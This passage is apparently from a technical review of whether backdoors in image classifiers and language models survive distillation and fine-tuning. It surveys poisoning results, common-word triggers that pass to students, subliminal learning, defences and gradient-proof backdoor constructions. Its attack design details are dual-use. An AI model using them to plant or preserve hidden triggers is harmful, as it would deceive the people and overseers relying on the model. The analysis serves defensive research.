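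The attack doesn't need many images. Replacing a tenth of the deer pictures with poisoned ones (500 images, or 1% of the query set) gave an attack success rate of about 75%. In a version of the experiment with more poison, the rate stayed at 99% or above even when the student was shrunk to about a quarter of its original number of weights.

These results weaken the comparison with handwashing, which is supposed to do no harm to clean hands. A defender who distils a clean model on images from an untrusted source may end up with a backdoored student. But the attacker must know how the clean teacher will classify each altered image, and the experiments cover only two pairs of classes, deer to frog and Chihuahua to Egyptian cat. Ma and colleagues suggest rejecting images whose classification changes after a small transformation, but they didn't test this.

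### Searching for disagreement

Some defenders have no real inputs. A hospital, for example, may share a model but not its patients' scans. Data-free distillation uses synthetic inputs instead. According to *ZOPGA-KD* (2026), which presents a new version of this method, the synthetic inputs should be distributed much like the original data.

Random noise would make a poor query set, so many methods search for inputs the student can still learn from. They often use another network, called a generator, to turn random numbers into images. Training alternates between two steps.

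1. The generator changes its images to increase the disagreement between the suspect model $T$ and the student $S$:

$$\max_{P}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))\big],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of generated images and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities.

2. The student trains on those images to reduce the same disagreement.

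The generator then searches for new images on which the teacher and student still differ. This works well for ordinary knowledge, because the student keeps training on what it hasn't yet learned. But the student hasn't learned the backdoor either, so the search can drift towards the trigger.

In the earlier example, the sign classifier gave an ordinary stop sign probabilities of 0.867 for "stop", 0.117 for "speed limit" and 0.016 for "warning". If the student has learned to match these exactly, the divergence is zero. If adding the yellow square changes the suspect model's probabilities to, say, 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, while the student's stay the same, the divergence rises to about 2.03. A generator that happens to produce something a little like a yellow square may therefore get a higher score, and training may push it towards images that resemble the square more closely.

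The theoretical guarantee assumes random queries from $D$, so it doesn't cover this kind of query set. A search for disagreement can find the trigger much sooner than random draws would, however rare the trigger is in $D$.

Hong and colleagues give a similar argument, but it shows only that triggered inputs score higher, not that the search will reach them. To test whether it does, they distilled the same ten backdoored image classifiers they had used with clean images, this time with three data-free methods. ZSKT trains a generator as described above. CMI also searches for disagreement but adds goals that make the images look more natural. The third method takes 10,000 patches from a single large image instead of generating images.

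Each data-free method passed on between three and eight of the ten backdoors with an attack success rate above 90%. For example, the Trojan attack with a 3×3 patch worked on 96.8% of triggered images in the student trained with ZSKT, but on 1.7% in the student trained on clean photographs. These are 2023 results on very small networks, and newer data-free methods may behave differently.

Even with ZSKT, backdoors didn't always survive distillation. Triggers spread over the whole image tended to be lost, although the watermark, which is also spread out, survived 93.9% of the time. Survival also depended on the suspect model. The BadNets grid backdoor worked on 96.9% of triggered images after distillation from a 16-layer network, but on 4.6% after distillation from a 40-layer one. On traffic signs, however, every backdoor tested with ZSKT survived.

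### Images without a trigger

Students taught on patches from the single image showed the watermark backdoor on 100% of triggered images and the grid backdoor on 99.6%. This result is harder to explain, because the patches contain no trigger and were made without the suspect model.

A query set can therefore transmit a backdoor even if it contains no triggers. A patch of texture from a random picture isn't an animal or a vehicle, so none of the classifier's classes fits it and the prediction is uncertain. Hong and colleagues suspect that some of these uncertain inputs activate the same neurons as the trigger. If so, the suspect model would give the attacker's class a higher probability than a clean model would.

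They tested this by training a simple detector to tell the suspect model's logits on triggered images from its logits on clean ones, then applying it to the patches. The detector flagged patches three to four times as often for the watermark backdoor, which was passed on, as for one of the invisible triggers, which wasn't. The generated images showed no clear pattern, so the drift explanation remains plausible but unproven.

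The definition of a backdoor allows for all this, because it limits disagreement only on inputs from $D$, and patches of a single image are not from $D$. It is less clear how far a query set can safely depart from the normal inputs. The students in *INK* stayed almost clean when the query images came from a different collection, so a moderate change of source seems tolerable.

### Defending data-free distillation

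Hong and colleagues propose a two-part defence. The first part, the Shuffling Vaccine, is a filter based on how image classifiers process a backdoor. A network's later layers contain many channels, each responding to some feature. Ordinary images use many of them, while a trigger often depends on only a few. If the defender randomly shuffles these channels, the network usually changes its answer on an ordinary image but may keep its answer on a triggered one.

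An input that gets the same answer before and after shuffling is therefore suspicious. The defence penalises the generator for producing such inputs. If the defender uses ready-made patches, the defence gives suspicious ones less weight in training. In one test, a score based on this idea ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one 98.4% of the time.

The second part, Self-Retrospection, works on the student near the end of training. It searches for one small change $\delta$ that alters the student's answers on as many images as possible, and then trains the student to ignore that change:

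$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\delta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x_i|\theta)\,\|\,S(x_i+\delta|\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $\delta$ has to stay below a fixed size. If the student has learned a backdoor, the change that the search finds may resemble the trigger.

The next table shows the results with ZSKT. The averages are calculated from the ten rows.

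| Attack | Attack success without defence | With defence | Clean accuracy without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 96.9% | 0.7% | 71.9% | 68.3% |
| Trojan, 3×3 patch | 96.8% | 33.3% | 80.9% | 71.7% |
| Trojan, watermark | 93.9% | 22.5% | 82.7% | 78.2% |
| Blended pattern | 74.4% | 23.1% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Trojan, 8×8 patch | 57.2% | 9.3% | 80.5% | 75.2% |
| BadNets, square | 37.8% | 1.9% | 80.8% | 77.9% |
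| Correctly labelled poison | 17.5% | 10.2% | 76.8% | 67.4% |
| Invisible change (L0) | 8.3% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Invisible change (L2) | 0.3% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 70.7% |
| Sig (spread over the image) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 72.2% |
| Average | 48.3% | 10.3% | 78.3% | 72.3% |

The defence clearly helps, but three backdoors still work on more than a fifth of triggered images. It also lowers accuracy by about 6 points on average, including where there was almost no backdoor to remove. With the patches from a single image, it cut the watermark's success rate from 100% to 21.8%, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 62.3%.

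Neither the Shuffling Vaccine nor Self-Retrospection is dependable alone. Some random shuffles don't expose the trigger, so the defence tries up to eight and looks for one that gives a small group of images unusually suspicious scores. Without this selection, the Shuffling Vaccine alone reduced the watermark's success rate only to 57.0%. Self-Retrospection alone left the grid backdoor working on 76.2% of triggered images, apparently because some other change affected the student's answers more strongly than the trigger did.

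Self-Retrospection also requires searching for a trigger, which relearning was meant to avoid, and it can find only triggers that resemble a small, fixed change to the image. The Shuffling Vaccine filter needs access to the suspect model's internal layers, so a defender who can only query the model for its logits could use a method such as *ZOPGA-KD* but not the filter. All ten attacks are older than the defence, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who had planned for it.

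Students taught on 10,000 real, clean photographs did better on both measures, with an average attack success rate of 5.5% and an accuracy of 75.5%. The photographs didn't need correct labels, so a defender who lacks the original data would probably do better to collect new unlabelled images of the same kind than to generate synthetic ones.

### Queries for language models

Suitable queries are much easier to find for a chat model, since there are large public collections of prompts. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured how often a backdoored model gives poisoned answers to such prompts. They planted five ordinary kinds of backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with three hidden behaviours. The hidden behaviour appeared in 24.5% to 100% of answers to triggered prompts and in 0% to 0.45% of answers to clean prompts.

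In the same study, prompts on topics a poisoner might target made up at most 0.24% of the public collections. Poisoning the suspect model more heavily wouldn't change that share, because the attacker doesn't choose the defender's queries. Liang and colleagues also designed an attack that makes poisoned content appear in many answers to clean prompts, so their reassuring figures apply only to ordinary backdoors.

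Even if only 0.45% of answers were poisoned, a query set of 52,000 prompts, the size of Alpaca, would produce about 230 of them. But if those prompts don't contain the trigger, the student is unlikely to learn to associate the poisoned answers with it, and the Qwen students trained on clean queries did not.

A defender might instead ask a language model to write the prompts, but using the suspect model for this is risky. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored language models tend to memorise the data that poisoned them, and that techniques for extracting memorised text can make them leak examples of the backdoor. If some of those examples ended up in the query set, the suspect model would supply both the triggered prompts and the bad answers.

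How often this would happen without a deliberate attempt at extraction isn't clear. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a student on prompts the suspect model wrote and then measures whether the backdoor survives. Until someone does, using a different model to write the prompts is safer.

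The defender can also screen prompts before training on them. Microsoft, describing the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues, says that a model's replies to an open request such as "Write a poem about joy" normally vary a good deal, but a trigger tends to make the model give one fixed reply. A prompt that produces an unusually predictable reply may therefore be worth checking. This screening would work better on a backdoor like the fixed refusal than on one whose replies vary.

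The disagreement that misleads data-free distillation may also be useful here. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean model until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered it, the difference was about 40 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with about 3 on prompts that narrowly missed the trigger.

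They use this to detect hidden behaviour, but a defender could also use it to choose queries. The defender would leave prompts with very large differences out of the student's training data and have a person inspect them. This is the opposite of what data-free distillation does, and it would have the opposite drawback. The student would miss any legitimate skills that the suspect model has and the clean model lacks, and those skills may be the reason for distilling the suspect model.

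## Can ordinary answers carry the backdoor?

Distillation can pass on a backdoor even when the query set contains no triggered inputs. The training that installs a backdoor may also slightly change the suspect model's logits on ordinary inputs. The model's final answers stay the same, so an accuracy test won't reveal the change, but a student trained on the logits can learn it.

Suppose a sign classifier has a backdoor whose trigger is a yellow square. The defender queries the classifier with a photo of an ordinary stop sign with yellow leaves behind it. The figures below are invented.

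| | stop | speed limit | warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model's logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Clean model's probabilities | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Backdoored model's logits | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Backdoored model's probabilities | 0.806 | 0.180 | 0.015 |

Both models answer "stop", so a student trained only on the answer learns the same thing from either. But the backdoored model gives "speed limit" a slightly higher probability for this photograph. If it raises that probability whenever the picture contains some yellow, a student trained on its probabilities for thousands of photographs will learn to associate yellow with speed-limit signs. The yellow square may then be enough to change the student's answer.

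Ordinary answers can carry the backdoor only if the shift in the suspect model's scores depends on something the trigger shares with ordinary inputs. If the suspect model raised the speed-limit score equally in every photograph, the student would lean towards "speed limit" in general but learn nothing about yellow squares.

If the model's output is only its final answer, the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ between the backdoored and clean functions is still tiny, so the theoretical guarantee can cover a student trained on answers alone. But if the output includes logits, the two functions differ on every photograph with some yellow in it. Even a small query set will then contain many disagreements, whether or not it includes yellow squares.

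### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues used this effect in the triggers they built from common words. Each main trigger has three words, such as "following", "given" and "sentence". Of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, 5,425 contain "given", but only 128 contain all three words.

A student could learn a whole trigger from its separate words. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chat model starts its reply in either English or French. The logit for French is normally 6 points below the logit for English, and each of the three trigger words shifts the difference by 2.5 points in favor of French. The probability of French is then 0.2% with none of the words, 2.9% with one, 27% with two and 82% with all three. A student can learn what each word contributes from prompts that contain no other trigger word. If it adds the contributions, it will usually reply in French to the full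 trigger, even if it has never seen the three words in one prompt.

In the main experiment, the suspect models were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and the students were clean 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. De Muri and colleagues distilled logits on four public query sets: Alpaca, the ShareGPT collection of real conversations, coding tasks and mathematics problems. The next table gives the results for triggers chosen with only Alpaca in mind, so the attacker had not anticipated the other three query sets.

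| Hidden behaviour | Query set | Student of a clean teacher, no trigger | Student of the backdoored teacher, no trigger | Student of the backdoored teacher, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in French | Alpaca | 0.0% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Replying in French | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 13.4% |
| Replying in French | code | 0.0% | 1.9% | 50.2% |
| Replying in French | mathematics | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.6% |
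| Answering harmful requests | Alpaca | 10.0% | 1.9% | 23.9% |
| Answering harmful requests | ShareGPT | 9.0% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Answering harmful requests | code | 9.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Answering harmful requests | mathematics | 20.0% | 15.8% | 24.0% |

The French backdoor clearly passed to the students, even on unanticipated query sets. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the trigger words being common in English and therefore appearing in most collections of prompts.

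With ShareGPT or coding queries, the trigger did little more than cancel the students' extra caution about harmful requests. The attacker had trained the backdoored teacher to refuse such requests unless the trigger was present, and its students inherited some of that caution. Without the trigger, they answered about 2% of harmful requests, compared with about 9% for students of a clean teacher. The trigger raised their rate to 8% or 9%, so they had learned to respond to it.

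An attacker can pass the backdoor to a student much more effectively by anticipating more query sets. When the trigger words came from Alpaca, ShareGPT and the coding tasks together, a student distilled on ShareGPT answered 59.9% of harmful requests with the trigger and 6.4% without it.

The full trigger appears in 128 of the Alpaca instructions. Those alone might explain the transfer, since a similar number of triggered prompts, 150, was enough to teach a backdoor to the student models of Sumit and colleagues. De Muri and colleagues tested this by starting with only the instructions that contained no trigger word, then adding those with three, two and finally one. Most of the transfer came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, probably because there were so many of them.

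Changing how the student trains offers little protection. De Muri and colleagues varied the number of passes through the data, the step size, the batch size and the share of weights they trained. In every set-up, the student replied in French to at least 28% of triggered requests.

### Is it a backdoor at all?

The first backdoors designed to survive distillation were in image classifiers. In 2021, Ge and colleagues published an attack in which the attacker trains stand-in students to find a trigger that passes through distillation. Cheng and colleagues adapted the idea to text classification in 2024. According to De Muri and colleagues, both attacks assume that the attacker knows which data the student will train on.

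*BackWeak* argues that many of these triggers fool clean models too. Some patterns, called universal adversarial perturbations, make an ordinary classifier misclassify almost any image they cover. If an attacker uses one as a trigger, it will fool the student even if the student inherited nothing from the suspect model. Only a comparison with a student of a clean teacher can show whether the student inherited the backdoor.

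*BackWeak* runs this control for its own attack and for that of Ge and colleagues. The suspect models classified images from CIFAR-10 or from 50 ImageNet classes. The researchers distilled each model into three smaller networks of different designs, using images the attacker had never seen. These are the attack success rates with ordinary logit distillation.

| Attack and data | Clean teacher | Its students | Backdoored teacher | Its students |
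|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 95.3–96.4% | 97.6% | 91.6–95.6% |
| *BackWeak*, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 3.4–3.7% | 100.0% | 93.1–99.2% |
| Ge and colleagues, ImageNet | 1.2% | 0.8–1.1% | 90.1% | 53.8–62.0% |
| *BackWeak*, ImageNet | 5.8% | 2.4–2.6% | 99.9% | 69.7–81.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the trigger from the older attack fooled students of the clean teacher at least as often as students of the backdoored one. On ImageNet, the trigger had no such effect on clean models, but installing the backdoor cut the suspect model's accuracy from 74% to 27%, too low for anyone to have used the model. Ge and colleagues did not release their code, so these results come from a reimplementation, and the original attack may work better.

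A 2025 attack called SCAR raises the same doubt. Its backdoor is supposed to be inactive in the suspect model and become active in the student, so testing the suspect model would not reveal it. *BackWeak* tested a simplified version. Students misclassified more than half of the triggered images only when the trigger was so strong that it made a clean teacher predict the attacker's class 88 percentage points more often.

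*BackWeak*'s own trigger, which is almost invisible, passes the control because it barely affects clean models but works on most triggered images in students distilled from the backdoored teacher. Even a plain white patch worked on 75% of triggered images after ordinary distillation. Backdoors with similar patches mostly disappeared when Hong and colleagues distilled backdoored classifiers on clean photographs, so the trigger's appearance can't explain the difference between the two results.

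Whether the backdoor passed to the student depended on how gradually the attacker had installed it. In *BackWeak*, an abruptly installed backdoor worked on every triggered image in the suspect model but on only 3.6% in the student. *BackWeak* suggests that abrupt training gives the network a separate rule for the trigger, whereas gradual training mixes the trigger with the features the network uses for ordinary images and so shifts its outputs on those images too. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gradual training also has a drawback for the attacker, since the gradually backdoored CIFAR-10 model scored 88.0% on clean images, against 90.6% for the clean model.

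Liu and colleagues designed an attack, also called INK, whose trigger is a property that every photograph has to some degree. The suspect model gives the attacker's answer whenever an image's brightness varies unusually strongly from pixel to pixel. An attacker can increase this variation without making the image look odd. After distillation on trusted data, the backdoor worked on 85% to 100% of triggered images in all 14 combinations of data, student and attack version.

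INK relies more on queries that trigger the backdoor than on shifted outputs. In one version, the attacker sets the threshold so that about 1% of the training images exceed it. In a query set of 50,000 similar, unaltered photographs, about 500 would then also exceed it and receive the attacker's answer. Training on answers alone would not prevent this.

### Traits in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a language model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.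 When they ask the fine-tuned model for its favourite animal, its answer is often "cat".

The student in these experiments starts from the same model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues report that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This matters for relearning because a defender might use a fresh copy of the suspect model's public base model as the student. That copy lacks the changes that installed the backdoor, but it shares the suspect model's starting point.

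Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single training step. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers some loss $L$, such as its error on a hidden task. The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's new outputs, on any inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step cannot raise $L$, and it lowers $L$ if the teacher's outputs on those inputs changed.

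The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs. The teacher's step is $\delta=-\eta\nabla L(\theta_0)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Let $J(x)$ be the table of slopes that shows how much each output on input $x$ changes with each weight. A small step $\delta$ changes the teacher's outputs by about $J(x)\delta$, so the student's first step towards them, with step size $\alpha$, is

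$$\Delta=\alpha\,\mathbb E_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,\delta .$$

The effect of this step on the teacher's loss is approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta=-\frac{\alpha}{\eta}\,\mathbb E_x\,\|J(x)\,\delta\|^2\le 0 .$$

A square is never negative, so the loss cannot go up. The student needs the same starting weights as the teacher because both steps use the same matrix of derivatives.

A model with only two weights, both starting at zero, shows how ordinary answers can carry a hidden trait. Its output on ordinary inputs is the sum of the two weights, and the trait depends on the first weight alone. The teacher's training raises the first weight to 1, so its ordinary output also becomes 1. The student starts from the same zero weights and is trained only to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5, and the student acquires half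 of the trait. If the ordinary output had depended on the second weight alone, the teacher's change would not have affected it, and the student would have acquired none of the trait.

The loss $L$ can measure how well a backdoor works on triggered inputs, so the theorem applies to backdoors too. But the size of the effect depends on $\|J(x)\delta\|^2$, which measures how far the teacher's outputs on the queries have moved. A backdoor that leaves ordinary outputs almost unchanged gives the student very little to learn from.

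Real distillation takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets the theorem as applying only near the shared starting point, without guaranteeing that later steps will keep moving in the teacher's direction. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed the later steps in a small network for handwritten digits. The student trained only on the teacher's auxiliary outputs, which do not stand for any digit, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps pointed at least slightly towards better digit classification. The average agreement with that direction was tiny, with a cosine of 0.0075 where 1 means the same direction, but it accumulated over training.

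### When traits fail to pass

The effect is easy to disrupt in language models. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on training with LoRA, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose adjustable size is called its rank. Traits passed best at a middle rank, which differed from one animal to another, and did not pass at all when the researchers trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect from training all the weights in three models. Plain gradient descent didn't produce the effect either, although it fitted the numbers about as well as Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight.

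Transfer also depends on the student's prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model biased toward wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. With that prompt, the student named wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training. Without it, the rate was 13%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that changes as small as shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text destroy the signal.

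None of this contradicts the theorem, which covers the direction of one step, not the size of the effect. But it means a defender can't assume that a trait will pass whenever teacher and student share a starting model. The Llama 2 students that lost ordinary backdoors in De Muri and colleagues' tests had the same starting model as their teachers.

A preference for an animal is a simple trait that applies everywhere, but a student that inherits a backdoor must also learn when to show the behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student can learn such a condition from numbers. They trained the teacher, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The student learned from 90,000 number sequences, using the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at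 each step. It then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training, 20.2% of prompts with other women's names, and 0.0% of prompts with men's names.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, had much less success transferring a backdoor that made the model refuse requests. Their Qwen and Gemma teachers refused at least 99% of prompts containing three common trigger words. Students trained on the teachers' logits for number sequences refused 5.0% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 1.1% for students trained on the numbers alone and 0.8% for the base models. The two studies differ in the trigger, the hidden behaviour and the details of training, and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

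More complicated abilities can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, which no language model could have learned beforehand. They then trained a student only on the teacher's word lists and general answers, with all numbers removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. In another experiment, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

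### Hiding the logits

Defenders can train the student on the suspect model's answers alone, without its logits. Mansurov and colleagues tested this with their three-word trigger, chosen from words common in the query set. The queries came from Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions with human-written answers. The percentages below are refusal rates on triggered prompts.

| Teacher and student | Student before distillation | After learning from answers | After learning from logits |
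|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7B to 1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, 1.7B to 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4B to 4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 4B to 2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 0.8% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

Training students on answers almost completely blocked the backdoor, and the students did not seem to lose much useful knowledge. In the same paper, a Qwen teacher that had trained on science questions raised its smaller student's score on a separate set of such questions from 50.0% to 57.3% when the student trained on answers, and to 56.7% when it trained on logits. A clean teacher produced no gain. The Gemma students hardly improved with either method, so the evidence that answers are enough to pass on useful knowledge is limited.

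If the suspect model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, its answers still carry some information about those probabilities. A slightly more likely word appears slightly more often, though the student needs many more examples to learn this. In Dubiński and colleagues' prediction task, a student trained on sampled words learned the right format but nothing about the random network. The researchers did pass on the French backdoor through sampled numbers, but this took 4.5 million sequences, fifty times as many as with probabilities, and a teacher modified in a different way. Letter counting passed more easily, with a student's accuracy rising from 27% to 60% after it trained on only 11,000 written answers to unrelated instructions.

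A defender can reduce this leak by always recording the most probable word instead of a random one. The shift then shows up only if it changes which word is most probable. This follows from how sampling works, but none of these experiments compares the two methods on a backdoored teacher.

Defenders who need the logits can still limit how much the student learns from them. *BackWeak* trained students on CIFAR-10 with a loss that combined the teacher's logits with correct labels, and varied the temperature and the weight on the logits. With half the weight on the logits and a temperature of 5, the backdoor worked on 97.4% of triggered images. Reducing the weight to a tenth lowered this to 18.5%. Reducing the temperature to 1, which leaves the small probabilities too small to have much influence, lowered it to 21.1%. Accuracy stayed within a point in both cases. Both rates are still well above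 the 3.7% for a student of a clean teacher. A defender without correct labels would have to use the suspect model's answers instead, and *BackWeak* does not test a student that learns from those answers alone.

### Changing the student or the queries

Choosing a student from another family should help against subliminal learning, since the theorem no longer applies and the owl preference did not pass between families. But it does not stop a backdoor that shifts the logits on relevant inputs. When De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Llama 2 model into a Mistral student, the student replied in French to 68.6% of requests with the trigger and 3.3% of those without it. In image classifiers, *BackWeak*'s backdoor passed to all three student designs, all different from the suspect model's.

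The Mistral student, by contrast, did not learn the trigger for the harmful-request backdoor. It answered 20.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so it had become less safe with or without the trigger.

Using queries that the attacker can't predict helps somewhat against triggers made of common words. For the trigger chosen with Alpaca in mind, the rate of French replies fell from 62.8% with Alpaca queries to 13.4% with ShareGPT, but only to 50.2% with coding tasks. Removing every prompt that contains a trigger word would be more effective, but the defender doesn't know the words, and any common word could be one of them. Changing the queries made no difference in *BackWeak*, where the backdoor passed on just as well when images from a broader collection replaced the CIFAR-10 queries.

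The defender can also clean the suspect model before distilling it. *BackWeak* tested Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small clean dataset and uses the copy to correct the original's internal activity. This cut the suspect model's attack success rate from nearly 100% to 5.8%, but also lowered its accuracy from 88.0% to 70.7%. The student trained on the cleaned model's outputs reached 85.7% accuracy, and the trigger worked on 3.3% of images, about the same as for a student with a clean teacher.

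These tests mostly concern attackers who expected the defender to use logits. An attacker who expects the defender to use answers instead can put the hidden content into the answers, as Liang and colleagues did in their attack on chat models. The content is then in the training text, where a defender has at least some chance of finding it.

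## Does fine-tuning the suspect model remove the backdoor?

Fine-tuning on clean data weakens many backdoors and removes some, but it can leave a backdoor untouched or hide it without removing it. A fine-tuned model starts with the backdoor in its weights, unlike a student trained by distillation, which would have to learn it from its training data. Fine-tuning therefore has to change the right weights to remove the backdoor.

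### Weights that clean data does not reach

Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change in it would alter the loss on the training data. Weights that serve only the backdoor may have no effect on clean inputs, in which case fine-tuning on clean data doesn't change them.

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show this. It scores a photograph of a sign from two measurements, $a$ for how octagonal the sign is and $b$ for how much yellow the picture contains:

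$$s=u_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1a)-u_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2b-c).$$

A positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit". Let $u_1=2$, $w_1=1$, $u_2=5$, $w_2=2$ and $c=1$. An ordinary stop sign has $a=1$ and $b=0.2$. The second unit receives $2\times0.2-1=-0.6$, so it outputs zero, and the score is 2. A yellow square raises $b$ to 1, so the second unit outputs 1 and the score falls to $2-5=-3$.

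The defender fine-tunes the network on ordinary stop signs, aiming for a score of 3, with the loss $\tfrac12(s-3)^2$. The slope of the loss is −1 for $u_1$ and −2 for $w_1$, so both weights grow. The slope is zero for $u_2$, $w_2$ and $c$, because the second unit outputs zero on these signs and would still do so after any small change. Once ordinary signs score 3, the weights stop changing, even if the defender keeps training. A sign with a yellow square then scores $3-5=-2$, so the network still classifies it as a speed-limit sign.

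Few real networks keep a backdoor this separate from the rest of the network. Suppose the threshold $c$ is 0.2, so that the second unit also responds weakly to ordinary photographs. The ordinary score is then 1 and the triggered score is −7. Clean training now changes the second unit, but the outcome depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The table shows the network before training and after one step.

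| | Before | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on yellow, $w_2$ | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Threshold, $c$ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Second unit's output, ordinary sign | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second unit's output, yellow square | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Score, ordinary sign | 1 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Score, yellow square | −7 | −3.5 | 4.3 |

At the lower rate, the step turns off the second unit on ordinary signs, but the yellow square can still activate it. After that, the unit gets no gradient, and the triggered score settles at about −3. At the higher rate, the threshold jumps so far that even the yellow square can't activate the unit. The ordinary score also overshoots its target of 3. Further training corrects that here, but in a large model a similar overshoot can damage ordinary skills.

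Weight decay, a common addition to training, can weaken even silent units. It shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting, whether or not the weight affects the loss. In the first version of the network, the second unit takes 5 points off a triggered sign, and the backdoor stops working once that deduction falls below the ordinary score of 3. This requires $u_2$, $w_2$ and $c$ to each shrink by about 23%. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, which are realistic for a large language model, that takes about 1.3 million steps, and few defenders would fine-tune for nearly that long.

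In a deeper network, clean training can disturb a backdoor even if no gradient reaches the backdoor unit itself. A unit in a late layer gets its input from earlier layers that ordinary inputs also use, and training can change those layers. Many language models also use activation functions that are smoother than ReLU and almost never output exactly zero. The zero-gradient argument explains how a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but we need experiments to find out how often it does.

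### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

An attacker can create the zero gradient on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor based on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An added part of the network checks each input for a valid signature and controls the output if it finds one. Nobody without the key can produce such an input, so this part stays inactive on every input the defender can try. If the part ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, training on clean data doesn't change it, just as it didn't change the second unit in the example.

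Their Theorem 2.3 goes further. Any neural network $N$ can be rewritten as a network $N'$ that gives the same output on every input, has one more layer and is larger only by a constant factor, such that

$$\nabla_{w}\,\ell(N'_{w})=0$$

for every loss $\ell$ computed from the network's outputs. Here $w$ stands for all the weights of $N'$. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so it never changes $N'$ at all.

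The proof places three copies of $N$ side by side, each with an output of 0 or 1, and adds a final unit that takes the majority. Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's output, so the majority stays the same. The final unit multiplies each copy's output by 1, adds the results, and outputs 1 when the sum is at least 1.5. Identical copies give the same output, so the sum is either 0 or 3, and moving the threshold anywhere between 0 and 3 has no effect. Changing any one of the multipliers to another value above −0.5 also has no effect. No small change to a single weight alters the output, so every slope is zero.

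This is less of a threat in practice than it sounds. The rewriting prevents fine-tuning from changing the ordinary task as well as the backdoor, and a defender who fine-tunes a model for hours without changing a single answer will suspect that something is wrong. Much of the effect comes from units that output only 0 or 1. Even without the extra copies, a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change such a unit's output, which is why people train networks with smoother units. A defender could try replacing the thresholds with smooth functions, which would give the weights a gradient again.

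The theorem covers only gradient descent. Random noise added to many weights at once can change two copies' answers together and overturn the vote. Pruning can damage two copies in the same way. Weight decay also falls outside the proof because it depends directly on the weights rather than on the outputs. Relearning isn't affected either, because $N$ and $N'$ answer every query identically, so a student learns the same thing from both.

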